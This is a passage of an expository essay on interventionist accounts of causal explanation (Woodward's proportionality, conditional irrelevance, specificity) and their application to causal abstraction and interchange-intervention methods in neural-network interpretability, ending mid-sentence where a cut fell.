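Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, found a variable that meets both conditions and still seems wrong. Its two values are scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the values of the cause match the values of the effect one to one. Under (P) as stated, this variable is as good as "red or not red".

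Anyone can construct such a variable for any event. One value describes the state that led to the event, in as much detail as one likes, and the other describes, in equal detail, a state that would have prevented it. (P) therefore cannot serve its purpose, which was to favor a coarse description over a fine one.

The example is artificial, but common experiments on networks use variables of the same form. A single ablation or interchange intervention compares only two activations of a component. It can show that the output depends on the component, but not what the output would be for any other activation. An explanation that rests on one such comparison has the same fault as the scarlet-or-cyan claim. Wu and colleagues make this kind of objection when they complain that some directions for factual recall had been trained on a single pair of facts.

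Woodward accepted the objection and replaced (P) with a new principle, (P*), for comparing claims that meet the minimal condition and concern the same explanandum. Under (P*), the better claim is the one that more fully displays the pattern of dependence that holds for that explanandum, other things being equal. "Red or not red" is now the better variable, because the scarlet-or-cyan variable leaves out crimson, green, purple and every other color.

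(P*) compares claims with one another. Someone who considered only the scarlet-or-cyan variable would find nothing missing, because the claim covers both of the variable's values. They could see the omission only if a better variable were available. The comparison includes only explanations that people can state.

### Two causes with the same effect

Shapiro and Sober (2012), in *Against proportionality*, argue against the idea that a cause should include no more than its effect requires. In their example, Y depends on X and equals 6 both when X = 3 and when X = 22. If X is 3, it would be absurd to deny that this caused Y to be 6 merely because X = 22 would also have made Y equal 6.

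The example also counts against condition (b) of (P), which penalizes any function that gives the same result for two values of the cause. The function in the example does this, but it still shows exactly how Y depends on X. (P*) has no condition like (b).

Some philosophers dislike that, without condition (b), (P*) can rank a very detailed variable level with a coarse one. For example, a variable could have a separate value for every shade of every color, with a rule listing the shades that make Sophie peck. This displays the whole pattern, so it ranks level with "red or not red". Rubenstein observes that Woodward thereby gives up trying to show that coarse explanations are better than fine ones. Woodward is content to show that they can be just as good. Once the target's redness is fixed, its exact shade makes no further difference to the pecking (he calls this conditional irrelevance),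 so an explanation may leave the shade out.

The finer variable can even be preferable. In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Hitchcock considers a 32-pound picture that falls from a hook that can hold only 20 pounds. Yablo's approach favors citing as the cause that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds. Hitchcock would cite the exact weight, W = 32, and add the rule that the picture falls if W is greater than 20. This separates what happened on this occasion from how falling depends on weight.

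Hitchcock prefers W because "more than 20 pounds" is chosen to fit a single effect. The exact weight also helps explain what the picture costs to ship, whether he can lift it, and whether a 40-pound hook would hold it. Woodward agrees that explaining several effects together can require a more detailed cause than explaining one of them alone. He suggests applying proportionality to groups of variables rather than to one cause and one effect at a time.

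### Lumping causes together

Preferring more complete explanations seems to favor those that mention everything that could bring about the effect, even when they are uninformative. Franklin-Hall supposes that Sophie also pecks when someone offers her food, tickles her chin or electrically stimulates her cerebellum. One can then define a variable that is "yes" if any of these happens or the target is red, and "no" otherwise. This variable covers more possibilities than "red or not red", but citing it explains very little about why Sophie pecked. Franklin-Hall describes such explanations as pitched so high that they cause "a kind of explanatory hypoxia".

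The pigeon problem also arises in ecology. Ecologists might explain a shortage of rabbits by a boom in the fox population. A flood, hunters, rabbit influenza or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens could also have caused a shortage. No ecologist would combine all these causes into one variable and offer that as the explanation.

Woodward answers by distinguishing variables from their values. One target cannot be both scarlet and cyan all over, so its possible colors are values of a single variable. But an experimenter can choose whether to tickle Sophie whatever the target's color, so tickling and color are distinct variables. A causal graph should therefore have a separate arrow from each variable to pecking.

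The graph with several arrows is better by (P*) because it shows more of what pecking depends on. If someone blindfolds Sophie, the color of the target stops mattering but tickling still makes her peck. A graph with one arrow from the lumped variable cannot represent this.

Franklin-Hall had anticipated a reply along these lines. She objected that if explanations may combine several variables, one could build an equally complete explanation around the scarlet-or-cyan variable, and the preference for red would disappear. But other variables would then have to cover the remaining colors, and they would not be distinct from the scarlet-or-cyan variable, because a target that is scarlet cannot also be maroon. Woodward's requirement that variables be distinct rules this out. (She also argued that such a contest would always favor the lowest level of description, which is a separate charge.)

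Rubenstein objects that Woodward needs to give an exact account of what counts as one intervention or one pathway. This is fair, though the lack of one matters less in a network, where researchers know every connection. Woodward's answer also implies that an explanation of a circuit displays more of the pattern if it includes what each attention head contributes. The heads are distinct variables, and describing the whole circuit as "intact" or "ablated" lumps them together.

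### Blanchard's defense

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, rejects lumping for a different reason. He considers single events, such as Sophie's pecking on one occasion. He argues that, for an interventionist, explaining an event means identifying interventions that would have changed it.

The explanation that cites red implies that changing only the target's color, to any color other than red, would have prevented the pecking. Cyan is one such color, so this explanation contains everything in the scarlet-or-cyan explanation and more. The lumped explanation implies that Sophie would not have pecked if there had been none of the following: a red target, food, tickling or stimulation. Unlike the explanation that cites red, it does not imply that changing the color alone would have been enough, because it is consistent with someone tickling her at the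 time.

Blanchard concludes that completeness is valuable only across alternatives that exclude one another, such as the colors of one target. This removes the reason for preferring the lumped explanation, but gives no reason for preferring the one that cites red. He therefore adds a principle he calls Specificity, which has little to do with Woodward's criterion of the same name. Under this principle, an explanation is worse if it combines the factor that was at work with others that were not, because it suggests that intervening on those others might have changed the outcome.

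He applies both principles to a window that broke when Suzy threw a rock at it at 3.8 meters per second. Any speed above 3 meters per second would have broken it. "The rock was moving faster than 3 meters per second" is a better explanation than one that compares 3.8 with a single slower speed. It is also better than "either the rock was moving faster than 3 meters per second or a bomb went off", because there was no bomb.

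One might object that "a red target" is itself a lump, since it could be a red tile or a red shirt. If Sophie saw the tile, changing the color of the shirt would have done nothing. Blanchard replies that the phrase refers to the particular object in front of Sophie. Rubenstein still suspects that the principle will rule out many ordinary causes unless Blanchard says more about which features of the world belong together.

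Blanchard accepts that a list of every cause of pecking can be a good answer to the general question of why pigeons peck. Likewise, an explanation of why a language model refuses requests in general may describe several mechanisms, each with its own variables. But an explanation of a single refusal should identify the mechanism that produced it.

### Two neurons

In a small invented network, two neurons, h₁ and h₂, each take the value 0, 1, 2 or 3. An output unit adds them and fires if the sum is at least 3, which happens in 10 of the 16 possible states. The explanandum is whether the unit fires. The cause can be described in at least four ways, and applying (P*) yields a verdict on each.

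An explanation that cites only h₁ identifies a cause, since raising h₁ from 1 to 2 with h₂ held at 1 makes the unit fire. But it omits the dependence on h₂. The value of h₁ determines whether the unit fires only when h₁ is 3. If h₁ is 0, 1 or 2, the unit fires for one, two or three of the four values of h₂, respectively. Woodward usually reserves the word "proportionality" for badly chosen variables and treats an omitted cause as a missing arrow in the causal graph, but he admits that this distinction is somewhat arbitrary because the underlying defect is the same.

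The pair (h₁, h₂), together with the rule for firing, displays the full pattern. The pair distinguishes 16 states when two would be enough, but (P*) does not penalize extra detail.

**The sum h₁ + h₂** is a direction in the two-dimensional space of activations and takes seven values, from 0 to 6. The unit fires when the sum is 3 or above, so the sum also displays the full pattern.

The variable **"sum at least 3"** has only two values, yes for firing and no for not firing, and again no relevant detail is missing.

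(P*) therefore rules out only h₁ alone. The older principle (P) would also have ruled out the pair and the sum, because many changes in their values leave the output unchanged. Yet it would have allowed a variable whose only values are (0, 0) and (3, 3), which omits the other 14 states. List and Menzies would be stricter still about causes. If the network is in the state (2, 2), they would say that only the sum's being at least 3 made the difference. Neither the exact state nor the sum's being 4 would qualify, since (1, 2) would also have made the unit fire.

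Woodward's answer about lumping implies that the sum and the yes-or-no variable are as good as the pair only if the explanation takes the connections as given. The neurons are distinct variables, and both the sum and the yes-or-no variable combine them. Suppose someone cuts the connection from h₁ to the output unit. A network in the state (3, 0) stops firing, but one in the state (0, 3) keeps firing, although the sum is 3 in both. Only the pair can represent this difference.

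Now suppose the output is graded and equals h₁ + h₂, rather than just firing or not. The yes-or-no variable has only two values, so it cannot account for all seven values of the output. For example, moving from (1, 2) to (3, 3) raises the output from 3 to 6, but the answer to "is the sum at least 3?" remains yes. Setting the variable to "yes" is also now ambiguous, because it could produce an output of 3, 4, 5 or 6.

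| Cause | Number of values | Firing or not | Graded output |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ alone | 4 | Omits h₂ | Omits h₂ |
| The pair | 16 | Complete | Complete |
| The sum | 7 | Complete | Complete |
| "Sum at least 3" | 2 | Complete | Omits differences within "yes" and within "no" |

Of the four variables, the sum is the coarsest that works for both outputs, so Hitchcock's argument about the picture would support choosing it over the yes-or-no variable if a researcher wanted to explain both.

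Real experiments also involve a choice between a graded and a two-valued explanandum. In the dispute over the direction in GPT-2's MLP block, Makelov and colleagues measured how far patching shifted the model's preference between two names, while Wu and colleagues counted how often patching changed the model's answer. A variable that fully accounts for whether the answer changes could still omit much of what the preference depends on. We can therefore use (P*) to rank explanations of the model's behavior only after specifying which of the two we want to explain.

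## When fine detail can be dropped: conditional irrelevance and causal abstraction

In the two-neuron network, the variable "sum at least 3" explained the firing of the output unit as completely as the exact state of both neurons did. We can confirm this by checking all 16 states. A layer of a language model has too many states to check one by one, so a researcher who wants to replace thousands of activations with one coarse variable needs a general condition under which nothing relevant is lost, and a way to test whether a network meets it.

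### Woodward's condition

Woodward states such a condition, conditional irrelevance, for an explanandum E, some coarse variables X and some finer variables Y. The finer variables are irrelevant to E conditional on the coarse ones if:

- Interventions on the X variables can change E.
- Interventions on the Y variables can change E.
- Once someone fixes the X variables, no change to the Y variables that is consistent with those fixed values changes E.

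Woodward illustrates this with a gas. The fine variables are the positions and momenta of its molecules, which take six numbers per molecule, and a liter of air contains more than 10²² molecules. These variables affect the pressure, since speeding up the molecules in a sealed container raises it. But if an experimenter could change the molecules' positions and momenta while keeping the temperature and volume the same, the pressure would almost certainly stay the same too. An explanation of the pressure that gives the temperature and volume can therefore omit the other details about the molecules.

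Woodward says that this holds for all arrangements of the molecules except a set of measure zero, which means roughly that an arrangement picked at random has no chance of being an exception. Whether it holds also depends on what we want to explain. To explain the jittery path of one speck of dust in the gas, we would need to know which molecules hit it and when.

Philosophers often defend coarse explanations by appealing to multiple realizability, the fact that different fine states can produce the same coarse state. Conditional irrelevance is a much stronger condition, because it requires that none of the differences among fine states with the same coarse value affect E. Total cholesterol is multiply realizable, but the mixture of LDL and HDL still affects the heart when the total is fixed. In a network, nearly any single number computed from a thousand activations, such as their average,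 is multiply realizable, whether or not it explains anything.

When the condition holds, the coarse variables satisfy (P*) as well as the fine ones do, as redness did for Sophie's pecking. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who observe that nobody has to model quarks to model a bulldozer. The coarse explanation is good enough, and it is the only one available. Goldenfeld and Kadanoff don't argue that an explanation in terms of quarks would be inferior if someone could produce it.

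If the condition fails, the explanation must include some of the fine detail. Woodward thinks it plausible that facts about the brain affect many psychological phenomena even when one holds the psychological variables fixed. If so, an explanation that uses both kinds of variable would be better than a purely psychological one. Similarly, if some neurons still affect a model's refusals when a researcher holds a "refusal" feature fixed, an explanation of the refusals should cite those neurons along with the feature.

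### The three-number adder

Woodward mentions that other researchers, including Krzysztof Chalupka, have developed similar ideas in more formal detail. Their work forms part of the theory of causal abstraction, which relates a fine causal model of a system to a coarse one. For a neural network, the fine model has activations as its variables. The coarse model is a short algorithm with a few variables, and a map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening:

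τ(network on input x, with activations set to i) = algorithm on input τ(x), with variables set to τ(i).

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains how to test this with interchange interventions. Its example is a network that takes three numbers a, b and c, each from 0 to 9, and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that the network first computes a + b, stores the result at some location L, and then adds c.

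On the input (1, 2, 3) the network outputs 6. The researcher then runs it on (4, 5, 6), saves the activations at L, and inserts them into the run on (1, 2, 3). In the algorithm, the matching intervention changes the stored sum from 3 to 9 and leaves c at 3, so the algorithm outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, the two agree on this case.

One such case proves little. In this example each number in the second input is 3 greater than its counterpart in the first, so the output would also be 12 if L carried a and c, or b and c. A second test with (4, 5, 9) separates these hypotheses:

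| What L carries | Output with (4, 5, 6) | Output with (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| c alone | 9 | 12 |
| a and b | 12 | 12 |
| a and c | 12 | 15 |
| All three numbers | 15 | 18 |

If the hypothesis is right, only the sum of a and b in the second input matters, not their individual values or the value of c. There are 100 inputs in which a + b = 9, such as (0, 9, 4) and (7, 2, 2), and inserting the activations at L from any of them into the run on (1, 2, 3) should give 12. This tests conditional irrelevance, because the activations at L may differ in many ways across those 100 inputs, but none of the differences should affect the output given that the sum is 9.

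Interchange interventions insert only activations that some input produces, so the test covers fewer cases than Woodward's definition, which concerns every change to the fine variables that leaves the coarse ones fixed.

A full test would use every pair of inputs, a million in all. Researchers usually take a sample and report the share of cases in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. They call this share interchange intervention accuracy, or agreement for short. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm.

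### Learning where to look

The adder's location L was simply given. In a real network a researcher has to find it, and it may not coincide with any set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden units are

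h₁ = x₁cos 20° − x₂sin 20° and h₂ = x₁sin 20° + x₂cos 20°,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero.

The hidden units are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both. If h₁ stood for the first input alone, inserting its value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) would change the answer to "true". Instead, h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, the total is −0.26, and the answer remains "false". If the researcher rotates the state back, replaces the first coordinate with its value from the run on (1, 1), and then restores the rotation, the total is 0.08 and the answer is "true", as the algorithm predicts.

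Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained language model, so Geiger and colleagues find it by training. Their method, distributed alignment search, works as follows:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm with at least one intermediate variable, such as a + b, and chooses a layer and a number k of dimensions for each variable.
2. The researcher assembles examples, each with a base input, a source input, and the output the algorithm gives when its variable takes the value from the source.
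3. For each example, a computer runs the network on both inputs and multiplies both hidden states by a rotation matrix R. It replaces the first k coordinates of the base state with those of the source, reverses the rotation, and lets the network finish.
4. It compares the output with the algorithm's and adjusts R to reduce the error. The network's own weights never change.
5. After many rounds, the researcher measures agreement, preferably on new examples.

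The coordinates left over after step 3 form a subspace for everything else. Grant and colleagues describe a version that reserves one subspace for activity that should not affect behavior. In the original method, finding the right k takes trial and error, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a variant that learns it during training.

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a small network that is given two pairs of objects and trained to answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. In the first hidden layer, they found a rotation that gave 100% agreement with an algorithm that checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Agreement with an algorithm that only stores the first object was about 50%, no better than guessing.

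They also studied BERT, a language model from 2018, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. For example, "a man is talking in a taxi" implies "a man is talking in a car". They found a subspace that agreed perfectly with a variable for whether the first word implies the second. A second rotation split this subspace into two parts that represented the identities of the two words, with agreement of 97% to 98%. The network had apparently stored both words together and not yet computed the relation between them. In the network that judged pairs of objects, the same procedure failed to split the variable for whether a pair matches.

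The adder has the same ambiguity, because a location that stores a and b separately passes every test in the table. Replacing both numbers also replaces their sum. High agreement therefore shows that the sum alone is enough to describe the location when explaining the output, but not that the network has already added the numbers there.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied the method to a real adder. They trained GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, and searched each of its 12 layers for the variables of several algorithms. They could locate each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, and only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the sum of any other pair, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right, but it never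 fitted perfectly. They concluded that the network represents different quantities for different inputs at these layers.

An algorithm that adds all three numbers in one step had perfect agreement at every layer. Because its only intermediate variable is the answer, this agreement shows that the chosen subspace is large enough to carry the input's whole effect on the output, but not how the network adds the numbers.

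### The triviality objection

A rotation is a restrictive kind of map, and the definition of causal abstraction does not require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

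- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Networks in use meet these assumptions at least approximately. If the theorem applies, a map with perfect agreement exists for every algorithm, so finding one doesn't show which algorithm a network uses.

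The adder shows how a map does this. Suppose a network adds b and c first, so that at some layer it holds a and s = b + c, and then outputs a + s. That layer also holds a trace of b, called t, which later layers ignore. A researcher who believes the network computes a + b first can describe this state with three new coordinates, u = a + t, v = a and w = s − t. For the input (1, 2, 3), u = 3, v = 1 and w = 3.

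The researcher changes u to 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), and translates back. Since v is still 1, a is 1 and t must be 8. Since w is still 3, s must be 11. The network outputs 1 + 11 = 12, as the wrong hypothesis predicts, and the same happens for every other pair of inputs. The map reads the unused trace of b and writes a new sum into the part of the state that the network uses, so the map does the addition that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

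This map needs only simple arithmetic, but other cases may need maps too complex to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of increasing complexity. On the task with two pairs of objects, agreement under rotations fell sharply by the third layer, as in the earlier work. With a complex non-linear map, agreement was nearly perfect at every layer. The most complex map still achieved over 80% agreement in an untrained network with random weights.

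They found the same with language models from the Pythia family, which range from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They used the same two-name task as Makelov and colleagues, and the algorithm's variable recorded the order in which the names appeared. The two smallest models never learned the task, and the largest began to succeed only after about 3,000 training steps. Yet a complex map achieved perfect agreement in untrained models of every size. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

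For the algorithm that stores the first object, agreement stayed near 50% even with the non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was not powerful enough, because the network's activations seem to contain the object's identity. In the task with names, a map trained on one set of names also failed on sentences with new names.

### Limiting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. A rotation cannot exploit the trace of b in the last example. Its closest option is the direction that weights a and t equally, and exchanging the activation along that direction moves the output from 6 to 9 instead of 12. We also have some reason to expect simple maps to find what a network uses, since the next layer first multiplies activations by a matrix and so can easily read anything stored along a direction.

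Sutter and colleagues' results support this up to a point. With linear maps, agreement rose during training roughly as the largest Pythia model learned the task, and approached 100% only at the end. But agreement sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found something similar in 2023 in networks with random weights. Rotations did not work in small networks, but agreement rose once the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input, because there was more accidental structure for the search to find. The misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 were also linear.

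Limiting the map can also hide real variables. Some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, store an item's identity in the direction of their activation and its position in the activation's size, so a rotation cannot separate the two. When Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reviewed the evidence in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear code in a large pretrained language model, but researchers had mostly searched with linear methods.

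Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps to researchers who have reason to think the features they want are linear. Everyone else has to balance agreement against complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do it. The same dispute arose earlier over how powerful a probe should be, and they say it was never settled.

*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking hypotheses from linguistics, for example from rules about how sounds change in certain positions. Limiting the algorithms in this way, rather than the map, would discourage researchers from testing arbitrary algorithms until one fits. It doesn't answer the objection, because an unrestricted map would still fit a well-motivated algorithm to a network that does not use it.

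### Implementation and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but deny that it is a disaster. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if some relabeling of the network's states makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network. They agree that if any relabeling counts, nearly every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. But they hold that a claim about implementation may be true and still explain very little, much as Woodward says of causal claims.

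They give an example with two circuits that take a left and a right pair of objects. The first checks whether each pair matches and answers "yes" if the two results are the same. The second also checks the left pair, but it ignores the result and computes the answer directly from all four objects. One can still relabel the second circuit so that it implements the first, by defining the missing result for the right pair as "yes" when the left result and the final answer agree, and "no" otherwise.

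The relabeling has a drawback when someone intervenes on the circuit. To set the left result to "no match", an experimenter must replace the rule that computes the answer with one that uses only the right pair. Geiger and colleagues argue that interventionism alone gives no reason to object, since the relabeling lets an experimenter control the circuit completely and correctly answer every what-if question about the algorithm.

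That may concede too much. An intervention in Pearl's sense fixes one variable and leaves the other rules unchanged. In the second circuit, fixing the left result never changes the answer, so the left result fails Woodward's minimal condition for being a cause. A defender of the relabeling can reply that this verdict depends on treating the circuit's original variables as the real ones, which is the problem Eberhardt raised. In a physical circuit or a neural network, however, there is some reason to prefer the original variables, because the connections run between them.

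Geiger and colleagues try to distinguish an explanation from an arbitrary relabeling by considering what explanations are for. People usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, not only to explain behavior they have already observed, and a task such as judging whether things match has no sharp boundary. If a child really compares the results for two pairs, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should be able to judge pairs of arrows without further teaching. An arbitrary relabeling does not support this kind of prediction. They cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict whether a language model would succeed on unfamiliar versions of a task.

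The failure of the complex map on new names fits this reply well. Researchers can expose many bad maps by testing them on inputs unlike those used in training. But the theorem guarantees a map that works for every input in the domain, so no test on those inputs could expose it. Only a change to the network, such as further training, might expose it. Success on a finite number of inputs also doesn't guarantee success on the next. A contributor to *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online discussion, points out that for any network and algorithm that agree on n inputs, one can construct another network that behaves identically on those inputs but disagrees with the algorithm on one more.

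### Comparing networks with each other

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, measure the degree to which two networks work in the same way, without having to name an algorithm. Their method makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behavior on the task. It then checks whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. Activations resemble each other if a linear function can convert one set into the other. The score is near 1 if the network's own variants resemble it no more than the other network does, and 0 if they always resemble it more.

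Sun and Toneva built transformers that used six known procedures to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the procedures sorted the list and two counted its members. Networks that used the same procedure scored high when compared with one another. Different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 against one another, but only 0.01 against the counting procedures. In the task with two names, comparisons averaged 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which matches earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

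The method distinguishes procedures that the triviality theorem would treat as equivalent, but only because it restricts resemblance to linear functions. Sun and Toneva note that if every map is allowed, any circuit for a task counts as an implementation of any interpretation of it. Their scores don't show which details an explanation may omit, since two networks can be alike without anyone knowing how either works.

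### How much influence may remain

Fine detail will almost always retain some influence in a trained network. Woodward allows for this by suggesting that a coarse explanation is acceptable if the detail is irrelevant for "almost all" of its values, or throughout a large range that includes the values most likely to occur. He adds that avoiding a more complicated explanation can justify ignoring influences that are small or rare, but he gives no numerical threshold.

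Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) also expect perfect agreement to be unusual, and they treat agreement as a matter of degree with no cut-off. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) defined this graded notion precisely. Sun and Toneva's definitions limit how far an interpretation may depart from a network's output and how far apart two equivalent interpretations may be, but do not specify values for these limits.

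Pîslar and colleagues let the researcher choose how closely an algorithm must agree with the network. Their method assigns each input either to an algorithm with intermediate variables or to a trivial one that specifies no steps between input and output. A stricter standard of agreement leaves more inputs with the trivial algorithm. The researcher can then report, for instance, how many sums the "first two numbers first" algorithm explains at a given level of agreement, without having to declare it true or false of GPT-2 as a whole.

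A single threshold for all studies would make little sense, because the same score can mean different things. Guessing gives 50% agreement on a task with two possible answers, and a complex map achieved more than 80% on an untrained network. A useful standard would have to compare the score with what the same kind of map achieves on a network that cannot do the task.

Which cases fail also matters. Suppose an algorithm for the adder agrees with the network in 90% of cases. If all the failures occur when c is 0, the researcher can restrict the claim to other values of c and lose little. If the failures are scattered for no apparent reason, the explanation probably omits some unknown variable that affects the output.

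Agreement usually measures only whether the network's top answer matches the algorithm's, so even a score of 100% does not justify dropping fine detail when explaining how much probability the network assigns to that answer.

Woodward's allowance for rare exceptions works well for gases, where nothing selects the unusual arrangements of molecules. But people search for unusual prompts that make a language model misbehave, so an explanation of refusal that holds for 99.9% of ordinary prompts may fail on the prompts an attacker would choose.

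## Specificity and its measurement

When conditional irrelevance holds, a researcher can leave out fine detail without making an explanation worse. But two equally well-described causes can still differ in the kind of influence they have. Woodward calls this difference specificity, a word he uses for two separate properties.

One is fine control. A dimmer and a toggle switch both affect how bright a lamp is, but the dimmer can produce many levels of brightness and the switch only two. Woodward adapted the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who called it influence. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, examines Woodward's definition, on which a cause gives fine control to the extent that:

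- Each of its values leads to only one value of the effect.
- Few of its values lead to the same value of the effect.
- Setting the cause can produce most of the effect's possible values.

The other property, called selectivity here, is having only one kind of effect. An antibody that binds to only one antigen is selective, while smoking, which harms many organs, is not. A dimmer that also controls the heating gives fine control of the light but isn't selective, and a toggle switch wired to a single lamp is selective but can only turn the lamp on or off.

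Both properties matter for the model that names capitals. If exchanging a subspace of its activations can make it output the capital of any country the researcher chooses, the subspace gives fine control over the answer. Ablation gives an attention head only two settings, intact and ablated, so it works like a switch even if the effect is large. Whether the subspace is selective depends on what else changes with the capital, such as the model's answer about the language spoken there.

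### The dispute over genes

A cell makes a protein using DNA, enzymes that copy the DNA into RNA, and further machinery that builds the protein from the RNA. Biologists often say that DNA determines which proteins a cell makes, but supporters of the causal parity thesis argue that all three are causes of the protein and that nothing justifies giving DNA a special role. Choosing between a neuron, a feature and a circuit raises the same problem, because all three pass the minimal test.

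The philosopher Kenneth Waters answered in 2007 that explanations should cite the causes that actually vary. The RNA molecules in a bacterium differ from one another because the stretches of DNA they come from differ. The enzyme that copies the DNA could also make a difference if it varied, but it stays the same. The answer is less clear in animals and plants, because their cells also splice RNA, cutting up the copies and rejoining the pieces in different ways, and the molecules responsible for splicing vary too. Waters therefore added that DNA gives finer control than the splicing molecules do, and Woodward defends a similar view.

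Weber finds that fine control fits much of what biologists say. Each DNA sequence yields its own RNA sequence. Several RNA sequences can yield the same protein, because most amino acids have more than one three-letter code, but the number of different proteins remains enormous. Splicing a single gene yields far fewer proteins, even when the gene has unusually many splice variants.

Weber's objection concerns transfer RNAs, the adaptor molecules that match each three-letter word in a messenger RNA to an amino acid. If someone held the messenger RNA fixed and replaced the transfer RNAs after each step of assembly, they could make any protein of a given length, so the transfer RNAs give about as much control as the messenger RNA does. No biologist would say that transfer RNAs determine the protein's sequence, but Woodward's definition allows any possible intervention, however outlandish.

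Waters's requirement of actual variation excludes the adaptors, which are nearly the same in all living things. It also excludes cases that biologists want to keep, such as the cells that develop into red blood cells. These cells make only hemoglobin, so their genes account for no actual variation in what they make. Weber proposes counting only "biologically normal" interventions, meaning changes that natural processes such as mutation could produce and that the organism would survive. This test rules out replacing adaptors halfway through making a protein but allows some mutations.

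Selectivity gives a different reason to single out a gene. Altering one stretch of DNA usually changes only particular products, whereas disabling a copying enzyme disrupts nearly everything the cell does. This reason is weaker for the many genes that affect several traits, and it depends on how one counts effects. A gene that makes an animal both taller and heavier has two effects, or one if height and weight are counted together as "size".

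Weber's problem is worse in a neural network. A researcher who can write any numbers into the last layer can produce almost any output, so intervening there gives excellent control on every task but little insight into how the model does any of them. A natural counterpart to Weber's restriction would be to count only activations that some ordinary prompt produces. Interchange interventions on whole components meet this restriction for each component taken separately, but an inserted activation may still form an abnormal combination with the rest of the run.

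### Specificity in bits

In *Measuring Causal Specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) turn fine control into a number. They use entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(E) = Σ p(e) log₂(1/p(e)).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 64 equally likely countries has 6. The specificity of a cause C for an effect E is the mutual information between them when an experimenter sets C (the hat marks this):

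I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ).

This measure of specificity is how much knowing the value the experimenter chose reduces our uncertainty about the effect, on average. If the experimenter sets the subspace to each of 64 countries equally often and the model always names the matching capital, the subspace carries 6 bits about the answer. The choice between ablating a component and leaving it intact has only two options, so it can carry at most 1 bit.

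Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity is well defined only relative to a probability distribution over the values of the cause, and that the choice of distribution can reverse which of two causes is more specific. Their example is the fruit fly gene DSCAM, which can be spliced in 38,016 ways. If all the variants are equally likely, splicing has a specificity of log₂ 38,016, or 15.2 bits. The neurons in one fly's brain all have the same DNA, so DNA has a specificity of 0 across those neurons.

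Weber replies in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* that the variants are unlikely to be equally common, and that uneven frequencies would lower the figure for splicing. He also thinks specificity should be measured over the variation that biologically normal interventions could produce, because the variation actually present differs from one population to the next. Such interventions could change splicing only a little, since the enzymes cut only where the RNA carries certain signals, and altering the enzymes would mostly stop splicing altogether. They could change DNA far more. Each position in a sequence can hold one of four bases, which is 2 bits if the bases are equally likely, so eight freely varying positions have a specificity of 16 bits for the RNA sequence.

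The measure also helps with the distinction biologists draw between permissive and instructive causes. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott 2017) considers proteins whose presence triggers the growth of an entire body part. The result is complex, but the protein works as a simple switch, so biologists say it merely permits the growth. A learned feature that makes a model refuse would likewise be permissive if it only started the refusal and other parts of the network determined the wording.

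### A measure of proportionality

Mutual information does not reflect how many values of the cause lead to the same effect. Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, therefore supplements it with the variation of causal information, H(E | Ĉ) + H(Ĉ | E), which is zero when the values of cause and effect match one to one.

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, notice that the two terms correspond to the two conditions in Woodward's older principle (P). If H(E | Ĉ) is zero, the cause's value settles which value the effect takes, as condition (a) asks. If H(Ĉ | E) is zero, no two values of the cause have the same effect, as condition (b) asks. They measure proportionality by dividing the mutual information by the joint entropy of cause and effect:

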